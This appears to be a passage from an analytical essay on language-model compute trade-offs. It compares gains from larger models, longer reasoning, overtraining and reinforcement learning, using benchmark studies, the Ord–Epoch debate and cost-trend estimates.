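These studies conflict less than they appear to. Their results differ partly because of difficulty, which depends on the model as well as the question. Wunderlich and colleagues found the largest gains on hard questions, where 15 to 20 times the computation raised the 70-billion model from 8.4 to 17.4%, compared with a rise from 94.4 to 96.6% on easy ones. They called a question hard if the model solved it less than 25% of the time, so the group included questions with a success rate of one in five, on which extra attempts help a lot. Extra attempts did little for PaLM 2-S* on the hardest fifth of MATH, probably because far more of those questions had a success rate close to zero.

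A small model also needs a way to recognise its good answers. Snell and colleagues trained a verifier specifically for the kind of problem they tested, whereas the Llama setups relied on votes and on the same general models reading proposals. A better judge may not have been enough, though, because the small models mostly didn't write good proposals. In a mixture of agents where 8-billion-parameter models wrote the proposals, replacing the final 8-billion model with a 70-billion one raised accuracy only from 51.2% to 52.9%. When 70-billion models wrote the proposals and an 8-billion model combined them, accuracy was 69.6%. Formal proofs and programs with thorough tests suit small models best, because software can check every attempt.

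Whether reasoning traces help also depends on the strength of the base model. When Boizard and colleagues trained on mathematical data, reasoning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on open-ended mathematics from 66.3% to 81.3%, but lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's from 14.5% to 9.2%. Wrong answers came with traces 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones, and small models often followed dead ends or restated the problem. A weak model therefore uses more tokens per question because it fails more often. Cutting off long traces didn't help, because the loss in accuracy cancelled out the saving.

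The studies also count training differently. The formula for k includes the small model's savings in pretraining compute. Wunderlich and colleagues counted only inference, as a user would. *Scale or Reason?* counted fine-tuning, which raises the total for reasoning because the traces are long, but it left out the pretraining of the Qwen models. A developer training from scratch would have to add that compute, which is greater for the 14-billion-parameter model.

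### Training a small model for repeated attempts

So far, the small and large models in the exchange-rate formula have been trained on the same amount of text. A developer who knows in advance that a model will make many attempts can also train it differently. The usual guide is the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter for a fixed training budget. The rule doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Training a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends is called overtraining, and many developers already do it to make their models cheaper to serve. Google's Gemma-7B, for instance, was trained on 6 trillion tokens, or about 857 per parameter.

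Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how far to go if the model will answer by repeated sampling. They set one limit on training compute, 6 × N × P, and another on inference compute per generated token, 2 × N × k, where k is now the number of attempts. Halving N lets a developer double both the training text and the attempts. One of their two methods predicts the loss, a measure of failure based on pass@k, as

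loss = E + A/N^a + B/P^b + F/k^c

E is the part that no resource removes, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. The remaining terms shrink as parameters, training text and attempts increase, respectively. The Chinchilla rule balances only parameters and text. When attempts are also included, the best model is smaller, because each extra parameter reduces the number of attempts the budget allows.

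The researchers fitted this formula to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 overtrained models that they trained to check the prediction. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, their best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and reached a pass@k of 49.9%. With the same two budgets, the best model that followed the Chinchilla approach had 455 million parameters and reached 27.3%. By the formulas above, the smaller model was trained on about 115 billion tokens and made 27 attempts, while the larger one was trained on about 9 billion tokens and made 2.

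Overtrained models scored highest on all eight tasks, though on some tasks the scores were so low that this doesn't mean much. The best score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was 0.14%. Overtrained models still did better after fine-tuning, although the recommended amount of overtraining was somewhat smaller. For example, on the science questions in SciQ, an overtrained 84-million-parameter model scored 66.8% after fine-tuning, while a 347-million-parameter Chinchilla-style model scored 57.6%.

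This result is better evidence for planning for repeated attempts than for choosing any specific model size. Roberts and colleagues tested only models below a billion parameters on short, simple answers, and scored them by pass@k, which assumes that someone can pick out the correct attempt. It is still unclear whether the same balance holds for models that write 50,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt. I expect the direction of the result to carry over to tasks with automatic checkers, but much less to questions where the answer has to be chosen by majority vote.

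### Luna, Terra and Sol

In July 2026 OpenAI released one generation in three sizes, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, each with adjustable reasoning effort. These models allow a better comparison of size and effort than most commercial releases do, but the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter counts, and Raschka reads the models as differing in training budget as well as size.

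At max effort, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) gave these results on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and office work:

| Model at max effort | Index score | Cost per task | Launch price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 51 | $0.21 | $6 |
| Terra | 55 | $0.55 | $15 |
| Sol | 59 | $1.04 | $30 |

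Sol cost five times as much per task as Luna, and its tokens were also five times as expensive. So the two models probably used similar numbers of tokens, and Luna cost less because its tokens were cheaper.

The curves of score against cost overlap most around Terra. For every Terra effort level, Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found a Luna or Sol level that scored higher at no extra cost, or the same for less money. At the top of Terra's range, that level must be Sol's, since Luna never scores above 51. Sol, the larger model, therefore did at least as well as Terra at max while using a lower effort level and costing no more than $0.55.

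At July's prices, Luna was the better choice for a buyer with less than about 20 cents to spend per task. Sol at low effort cost $0.18 per task in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Grok 4.3*, close to what Luna cost at max effort when it launched.

More effort helps Luna a great deal at first and then less and less. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5* lists every effort level on a later version of the index, with different tests, lower scores and a lower price for Luna:

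| Luna effort | Index score | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | 16 | 2,000 | $0.01 |
| Low | 21 | 3,000 | $0.01 |
| Medium | 25 | 4,000 | $0.02 |
| High | 32 | 14,000 | $0.04 |
| Xhigh | 35 | 24,000 | $0.09 |
| Max | 37 | 41,000 | $0.18 |

Raising reasoning effort from low to high adds 11 points and roughly quadruples the cost. Going from high to max more than quadruples the cost again and adds 5 points. The last doubling, from xhigh to max, adds only 2. At that rate, Luna would need at least four more doublings to make up the 8 points that separated it from Sol at launch. It would then cost more than $3 per task at launch prices, three times as much as Sol. This estimate is very rough because it mixes two versions of the index, and it is probably optimistic for Luna because it assumes that the gains stop shrinking.

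The overlap shifts when prices change. Luna's output price has since fallen from $6 to $1.20 per million tokens, while Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol* page now lists Sol at $20. A customer can now buy about 17 Luna tokens for the price of one Sol token, up from 5, although neither model changed in size. Terra's price has also fallen, so the July result that it was never the best choice may no longer hold.

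Using more reasoning in place of a larger model can save money but still be a poor choice for someone waiting for the answer. At max effort, Luna takes about 123 seconds to begin its answer and Sol takes 46. At low effort, Sol takes 3.4 seconds.

The benchmark results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) show how much the remaining gap depends on the task. The tables don't give an effort level for each score, but their index scores match the max-effort results, and a footnote singles out a competitor's score because it was not run at max. These are percentages:

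| Test | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 92.3 | 92.9 | 94.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 62.7 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 78.6 | 84.9 | 89.0 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 58.5 | 68.3 | 83.0 |
| ExploitBench (attacking software) | 33.2 | 52.9 | 73.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (abstract reasoning) | 0.18 | 0.8 | 7.78 |

Luna scores within about 2 points of Sol on GPQA Diamond and SWE-Bench Pro, so there is little reason to pay more for Sol on those tasks. On GPQA, all three models score so close to the maximum that the test couldn't show a large difference. On FrontierMath, the gap between Luna and Sol grows with difficulty, from about 10 points on the first three tiers to 24.5 points on Tier 4, where it amounts to roughly ten problems. If these scores were measured at maximum effort, a single Luna model has no higher setting that could close the gap.

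Several Luna attempts for the price of one Sol run might do better, particularly where a program can check the answers. OpenAI's ultra setting runs four agents in parallel by default, but the company's launch tables give ultra scores only for Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, several Luna attempts still seem unlikely to match one Sol attempt. If each Luna attempt independently had a 0.18% chance of solving a task, Luna would need about 45 attempts, and a perfect way to choose among them, to match Sol.

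## Better training or longer thinking: what made reasoning models stronger

When Luna scores higher at max effort than at low, the gain must come from longer reasoning, because the parameters are the same. The improvement that came with the first reasoning models is harder to explain, because training and reasoning length changed together. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Unlike GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, o1 was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, and it also wrote far more before answering. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o answers 9.3% of the 2024 AIME questions correctly in a single attempt, and o1 answers 74.4%.

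The cost of such a gain depends on how much of it comes from training and how much from longer reasoning. A developer pays for training once, but someone pays for the extra tokens every time the model answers a question.

### Converting a better method into training compute

In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The answer is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as a new method. They estimated it in four steps:

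1. Take the models in one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) that predicts a benchmark score from pretraining compute.
2. Choose a reasoning model and the ordinary model that its developer probably started from.
3. Find the point on the curve that has the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute there.
4. Divide that compute by the ordinary model's training compute.

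A simple version of the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + (C₀/C)^b)

where C is training compute, C₀ is the compute at which the score reaches 50%, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. Solving for C and dividing the two results gives

compute-equivalent gain = (odds for the reasoning model ÷ odds for the ordinary model)^(1/b)

The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. OpenAI's scores on GPQA Diamond are 77.3% for o1 and 50.6% for GPT-4o, which give odds of 3.41 and 1.02, a ratio of 3.3. With a slope of b = 0.55, picked to match Epoch's result, the gain is about 9. It would be 20 with b = 0.4 and 4.5 with b = 0.8. The gain therefore depends heavily on b, which researchers have to estimate from a small number of models.

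Ho and Berg's own fit gave roughly 9x for o1 at high effort over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. They think OpenAI used less than 20% more compute to train o1 than to train GPT-4o. They repeated the calculation on MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH) and OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems in the style of AIME), and for other OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude. The estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x.

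They divided the gain using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking". They assumed that Anthropic made it by adding reasoning training to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, the improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking measures the effect of training, and the further improvement with extended thinking on measures the effect of longer reasoning. The two effects were roughly equal. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so an even split of 10x means about 3.2x from each.

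Ho and Berg call several things about their method "quite suspicious". The gain depends on how long the reasoning model is allowed to work, so there is no single correct value. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so the "training" step includes some longer reasoning. They had few data points, and some models may have seen test questions during training.

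The fit also ignores improvements in pretraining methods. Later models in a family usually benefit from these as well as from more compute, which makes scores appear to rise faster with compute than they really do. As a result, the estimate of b is too high and the estimated gain is too low. Ho and Berg still take the results as fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks, which seems right even if the 9x figure is several times too high or too low.

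### Comparing the models at equal length

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that Epoch's even split overstates training's contribution. He reused Epoch's data and its assumption about the origin of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but included the token counts in the calculation.

Ord plotted the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet against the number of output tokens, with tokens on a logarithmic scale, and drew a straight line through them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell slightly below the line. The vertical distance from Claude 3.5 up to the line is the gain from training at an equal number of tokens. The rest of the gain comes from moving along the line to longer answers. In percentage points, the results were:

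| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the line for Claude 3.7 is 6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at the same number of tokens. At its longest setting, Claude 3.7 writes about 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scores 34 points higher. The line rises 28 points over that 30-fold increase, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase and 5.7 for each doubling. The 6 points from training at equal length are about equal to the gain from doubling the reasoning length once. Longer reasoning accounts for 28 of the 34 points, or 82%.

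The same line explains most of the disagreement with Epoch. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, and on this line those tokens are worth 6 to 9 points. Ho and Berg counted them as training, while Ord counted them as longer reasoning. If they go back to training, its share on MATH rises from 18% to somewhere between 34 and 44%, fairly close to half. (This is only a rough reconciliation, because Epoch divided compute-equivalent gains and Ord divided percentage points.)

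Ord's result depends on Claude 3.5 Sonnet being the right starting point, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 without extended thinking as an "upgraded version" of Claude 3.5. If the upgrade included other improvements, some of the 6 points came from them, and the effect of reasoning training at equal length is even smaller. So if the starting point is wrong, correcting it would probably strengthen Ord's conclusion.

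The straight line is a bigger assumption, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the true curve has to bend somewhere. The calculation also extends the line to shorter outputs, since even the shortest setting of Claude 3.7 writes more than Claude 3.5 does. If the real curve flattens there, it sits higher than the straight line, and training accounts for more of the improvement. Ord tried sigmoid curves instead on Mock AIME, where this matters most, and the gain at equal length was still much smaller than the gain from longer reasoning.

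All three results also come from one pair of models at one company. They show that most of the improvement from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 on these tests appears only when the model writes many more tokens. The split between better training and longer thinking could be quite different for later models, which were trained with far more reinforcement learning.

### 10,000 times the training or 100 times the tokens

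Ord discussed the later models in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published on 20 October 2025. The argument starts from a chart in OpenAI's announcement of o1. One panel plots AIME accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, with the numbers removed, but Ord judged that each covers a factor of about 100.

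Over that range, more inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase, while more reinforcement learning raises it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Gaining 60 points from reinforcement learning alone would therefore require increasing its compute by 60 ÷ 16.5 = 3.6 factors of ten, or roughly 4,300-fold. Ord rounds the ratio of the slopes to one half, which gives four factors of ten. The claim that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning gives the same improvement as 100 times as much inference compute comes from this rounding.

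A chart from the launch of OpenAI's next model, o3, shows a similar slope. Accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as training increases 10,000-fold. At that rate, a 60-point gain would need about 7,400 times as much training.

Scores rise half as much with a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning as with a tenfold increase in tokens, so ten times the reinforcement learning should be worth √10, or about 3.2, times as many tokens. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 reaches the same scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 also needs about a third of the tokens that o3 does on GPQA Diamond and the programming test SWE-bench. The GPT-5 comparison is weak evidence because it fits only if OpenAI again increased reinforcement learning tenfold, and Ord infers that increase from the pattern itself. New releases also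 include improvements unrelated to reinforcement learning.

If the exchange rate is right, adding reinforcement learning was an efficient use of training compute only while developers used little of it. When reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute, and every answer then needs only a third of the tokens for the same score. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, which xAI's launch chart suggested for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

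Ord also estimates that matching the jump between two early GPT generations would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Each of those jumps took about 100 times as much pretraining compute, which earlier work equated to roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute. Ord's estimate squares that 1,000 because it assumes the slope for reinforcement learning is half the slope for inference. The result is much less certain than the 10,000 figure, since a ratio of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would reduce it to 100,000.

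### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference compute, adding inference is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. It also agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs productively. But it disputes the 10,000x figure, and argues separately that the cost of any fixed level of capability falls quickly.

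The original o1 chart had no numbers on its axes, but *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord's later paper version of the argument, reproduces an OpenAI chart with relative compute values on both axes, and these confirm the factor of 100. Two other objections still stand, which are that the slopes come from a small number of points and that there is a lack of detail about how OpenAI ran the tests.

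Epoch's other objection is that better algorithms can change the slope. Its example comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes. They fitted this curve to the share of held-out problems that a model solves:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. B sets how fast the pass rate approaches A.

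On a logarithmic chart, the slope of this curve at its midpoint is about 0.58 × B × (A − R₀) per tenfold increase in compute. Both B and A depend on the recipe. Synchronizing training and generation more closely raised B with little effect on the ceiling, A, while more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. According to Epoch, the best recipe, ScaleRL, has more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. Doubling the slope would close the gap Ord found, but these experiments used much less compute than o1 and o3 did, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which recipe produced the o1 chart.

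The same curve is also a reason for caution about Epoch's optimism. With a fixed model, dataset and recipe, the pass rate can't exceed the ceiling A, however much compute goes into training. With a steeper slope, training reaches that ceiling sooner, and after that only a better recipe, better data or a larger model helps. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model raised the ceiling substantially.

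### Later evidence on the exchange rate

Later research makes a single exchange rate look unlikely. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. The larger models consistently gained more from the same amount of compute and data. Any ratio like 10,000 to 100 should therefore change with model size.

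It should also change with the task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted straight lines and sigmoids to the early part of their training runs and checked how well these predicted the rest. The accuracy of the predictions varied with the training data and the kind of test, so it is risky to extend a slope from AIME over several factors of ten or to other subjects.

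Another problem with training curves is that answers can get longer during training. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1, which has 35 billion active parameters, from a model that had not been trained on any reasoning traces. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), its scores rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of training over thousands of steps. Over the same period, Microsoft raised the output limit from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in four doublings and removed the length penalty with the last doubling.

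MAI-Thinking-1's score rose both because training improved its parameters and because it was allowed to write answers up to 16 times as long. If OpenAI also let answers grow while training o1, the slope Ord measured for reinforcement learning includes some gain from longer reasoning, and reinforcement learning at a fixed answer length would raise scores even less than Ord estimated.

For the early OpenAI models, accuracy did rise more slowly with reinforcement learning compute than with inference compute, as Ord argues, and Epoch doesn't dispute that. But his 10,000x figure describes one company's early training runs on a school mathematics contest, so it is a poor basis for predicting what another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would do today.

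### Why the credit cannot be divided cleanly

Ord's division of the MATH gain between better training and longer output depends on which is added first. Ord first measures the gain from better training at the old output length, then the gain from letting the model write more. He could equally have given the ordinary model more inference compute first and added the training afterwards. The order wouldn't matter if the two effects were independent.

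OpenAI's results for o1 allow a rough version of this second calculation. GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME with one attempt and 13.4% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, while o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt. If extra inference compute is counted first, it contributes 4.1 of the 65.1 points, or 6%, and training contributes the other 94%. On GPQA Diamond, the vote raised GPT-4o from 50.6% to 56.1%, closing 5.5 points of its 26.7-point gap with o1.

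The two calculations are not exactly comparable, because they use different models, 64 short attempts differ from one long one, and OpenAI did not disclose o1's token count. But the swing from 92% on Mock AIME to 6% on AIME is far too large for these differences to explain. GPT-4o gained little from the extra compute. Reinforcement learning made long reasoning useful, and most of the gain requires both the training and the tokens, so assigning that shared part to either one is arbitrary.

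The original model does much better by pass@k than by majority vote. When Cheng and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts per mathematics problem, reinforcement learning usually raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024, so the original model solved more problems when given enough attempts. For someone with a perfect checker, the training mostly reduced the number of attempts needed. There were exceptions on problems the original model almost never solved. On BoxNet, a planning task, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

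Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) look most closely at how training and length are connected, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They used 120 AIME problems to compare Qwen3-4B-Base with a version that they had trained by reinforcement learning. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% and doubled the average answer length from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens. Both models could write up to 8,192 tokens, so the original model had plenty of room for longer answers.

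Zhang and colleagues then had the original model write the answers while software compared its preferred next token with the trained model's at every step. Where the two differed, the software used the trained model's choice, which changed only about 4% of the tokens. These replacements produced 90.5% of the accuracy gain from training, raising accuracy to 18.4%. They also produced nearly all of the extra length, raising the average answer to 6,217 tokens.

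Simpler imitations did less well. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain. Rules that inserted words like "Wait" at fixed points did not reproduce the benefit of the later choices. Power sampling, which uses extra compute to find answers to which the original model assigns high probability, did not reproduce it either, and on these problems it was no better than always taking the most probable token. Zhang and colleagues warn that percentages like 90.5 and 35 overlap and should not be added up as separate causes.

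This was a small model with a short output limit, and its training added 9 points, compared with 65 for o1's. However, the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different model. It attributes most of the underlying ability to earlier training stages and argues that reinforcement learning, in only 1,480 update steps, made the model use that ability more reliably when it had a long token budget.

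Reinforcement learning doesn't always make answers longer. Meta trained its Muse Spark model with a penalty on thinking time. *Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) reports that on AIME the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then gave longer answers again as its accuracy rose further. Someone who applied Ord's method to this training run just after the answers became shorter would probably attribute more of the improvement to training than someone who applied it just before.

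## What newer generations do with the same budget

Ord and Epoch AI had to estimate how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from longer reasoning, using scores in which both had changed. A tester with access to several generations can avoid part of that problem by giving each model the same harness and token budget.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026) compares three releases from each of two model families: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues did the study at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The oldest of the six models came out in May 2025 and the newest in March 2026, and both developers have released stronger models since.

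### Six models in one harness

Every model ran at a high effort setting ("xhigh" for Anthropic's models, "high" for OpenAI's) and could write at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. The tests were Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, HLE without its multiple-choice questions, and HealthBench Hard, a set of medical conversations in which a judge model grades responses against doctors' criteria. The researchers used 86 to 100 tasks from each test except FrontierMath, for which they had 12 public problems.

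Depending on the test, one run could use 5 to 30 million tokens. Much of that is input, because an agent rereads its transcript at every step. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 steps use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per step. When a transcript passed 130,000 tokens, the harness had the model summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary.

A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In one condition, the harness showed whether each answer was right and ended the run at the first correct one. In the other, it confirmed only that each answer was saved. Each model made five runs per task in each condition. The harness also ended a run when a judge model rated at least three consecutive submissions as equivalent. Most failed runs ended this way, with tokens left unused.

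A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, which is generous in the condition without feedback because a user couldn't tell which submission was right. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered success rates on most tests, though not on SWE-Bench Pro.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's score at the usual published budget for a test with its score at their own, larger budget. These are averages over the six models and both conditions, with the spread across models. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget, since the budgets grew by very different amounts:

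| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

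Relative to the increase in token budget, the gain on Terminal-Bench is nearly as large as on FrontierMath. The raw gain is very small, but the budget grew by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The curves for SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, by contrast, are close to flat, at least with this harness.

On FrontierMath, the average gain is 11.7 points, or about one and a half problems, since each of the 12 problems is worth 8.3 points. The spread in gains across models is almost as large as the average, partly because the oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving at larger budgets.

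The HLE gain was 15.5 points when the model got feedback on whether its answers were correct and 8.3 points when it didn't. With feedback, a model can keep guessing until it is right. Someone asking a question whose answer nobody knows should expect a gain closer to 8.3 points, or less, because they would still have to choose among the submissions.

Newer models scored higher at the largest budgets on most tests. The study's rank correlations imply that, among the 15 possible pairs of the six models, the newer model scored higher in 14 pairs on FrontierMath, 14 on Terminal-Bench and 13 on HLE. On HealthBench, the newer model scored higher in 8 pairs, about as many as expected by chance.

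On some tests, the newer models' lead also grows with the budget. In 12 of 15 pairs on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the newer model's score rose faster with additional tokens once the models had begun to solve tasks. On HLE this was true of only 8 pairs. A FrontierMath comparison that stops at a million tokens therefore probably understates the difference between generations, while an HLE comparison with a small budget probably understates it less.

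Newer models also make better use of a single long run. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget, using pass@10, a generous standard that counts a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeds. Splitting the budget raised the average score across models from 41.7% to 60.6% on HLE, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. On all five tests, splitting the budget tended to help newer models less. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better on FrontierMath with one long run than with ten short ones.

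### More tasks, more dependably, sometimes with fewer tokens

An average score doesn't reveal whether a model solves a few tasks every time or more tasks some of the time, so McFadyen and colleagues measured three things separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes single lucky successes.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve the tasks within its reach.
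- Reliability is the share of runs in which it solves those tasks.

For each test, the analysis regresses each measure on release date and task difficulty. Dates are scaled so that the release-date coefficient gives the difference between the oldest and the newest model on a task of average difficulty. Efficiency is measured as the base-10 logarithm of tokens, so the coefficient of −0.174 for Terminal-Bench means that the newest model uses 10^−0.174 = 0.67 times as many tokens as the oldest, or 33% fewer. The analysis also includes 71 hacking exercises that the institute had already run on ten models with up to 50 million tokens each.

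| Test | Reach (points) | Tokens per solved task | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | −32% (not significant) | +60.5 |
| Hacking exercises | +48.8 | −75% | +21.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +24.8 | −33% | +14.6 |
| HLE | +18.8 | +7% (not significant) | +22.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | +9.7 | −49% | +0.9 (not significant) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | −19% | +10.2 |

Newer models improve mainly by solving problems that older ones could not and by succeeding more reliably. Reach rose on all six tests and reliability on five, while token use clearly fell on only four. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the hacking exercises, reach rose most on the harder tasks.

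The estimated token saving on FrontierMath is 32%, about the same as on Terminal-Bench, but 12 problems are too few to distinguish it from zero. The +63 and +60 are the largest numbers in the table and among the least certain. The problems are also public, so some may have been in the newer models' training data, which would raise both their reach and their reliability.

Measuring efficiency only on solved tasks could also be unfair to newer models, because they solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis on the tasks that every model could solve. On the 50 Terminal-Bench tasks that qualified, the saving was somewhat larger, at 39%. It was 22% on SWE-Bench Pro, 37% on HealthBench and 60% on the hacking exercises. HLE still showed no clear change. Only four FrontierMath problems qualified, too few for an estimate.

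A newer model can also use more tokens than its predecessor. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles that require tracking the changing states of several people. GPT-5 got 92% right with an average of 6,897 tokens, and the older o3 got 89% right with 5,869, so GPT-5 gave about 12% fewer correct answers per thousand tokens. But Ord found that GPT-5 needed only about a third of o3's tokens for the same score on GPQA Diamond, so neither ratio describes the two models in general.

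### What it costs to reach an old score

Generations also differ in how many output tokens they need to reach the same score. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort took about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached that score in December 2025 with about 5 million.

GPT-5.2 used 8.6 times fewer tokens than o4-mini, but the cost fell only about threefold, so each token was nearly three times as expensive. GPT-5.2 may well be the larger model, since o4-mini was the small version in its generation. The two configurations differ in generation, effort and probably size, so the comparison doesn't show which of them produced the saving. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold per year, the low end of Epoch AI's very rough estimate of 5 to 10 times per year for the general trend.

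Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated the trend from many more models. They took the number of tokens each model used on a test and multiplied it by the lowest price that any provider charged, using archived price lists from April 2024 to October 2025. Including the token count matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and expensive per answer. They then fitted

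log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log(odds) + β₂ × t

Here price is the cost of running the whole test, odds is again the ratio of right to wrong answers, and t is time in years. β₂ measures how the price changes over time at a fixed score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main estimates use only models that were on the frontier when they appeared, meaning no earlier model was both cheaper and more accurate.

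That yearly factor mixes several causes, and Gundlach and colleagues removed two of them to isolate algorithmic progress. Companies may cut prices because of competition, without any technical improvement. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should already keep its price close to the cost of computing, and the researchers repeated the fit on open-weight models alone. Hardware also gets cheaper, by about 30% a year for the same performance, so they multiplied the result by 0.7. These are the yearly factors, with 90% confidence intervals:

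| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, adjusted for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

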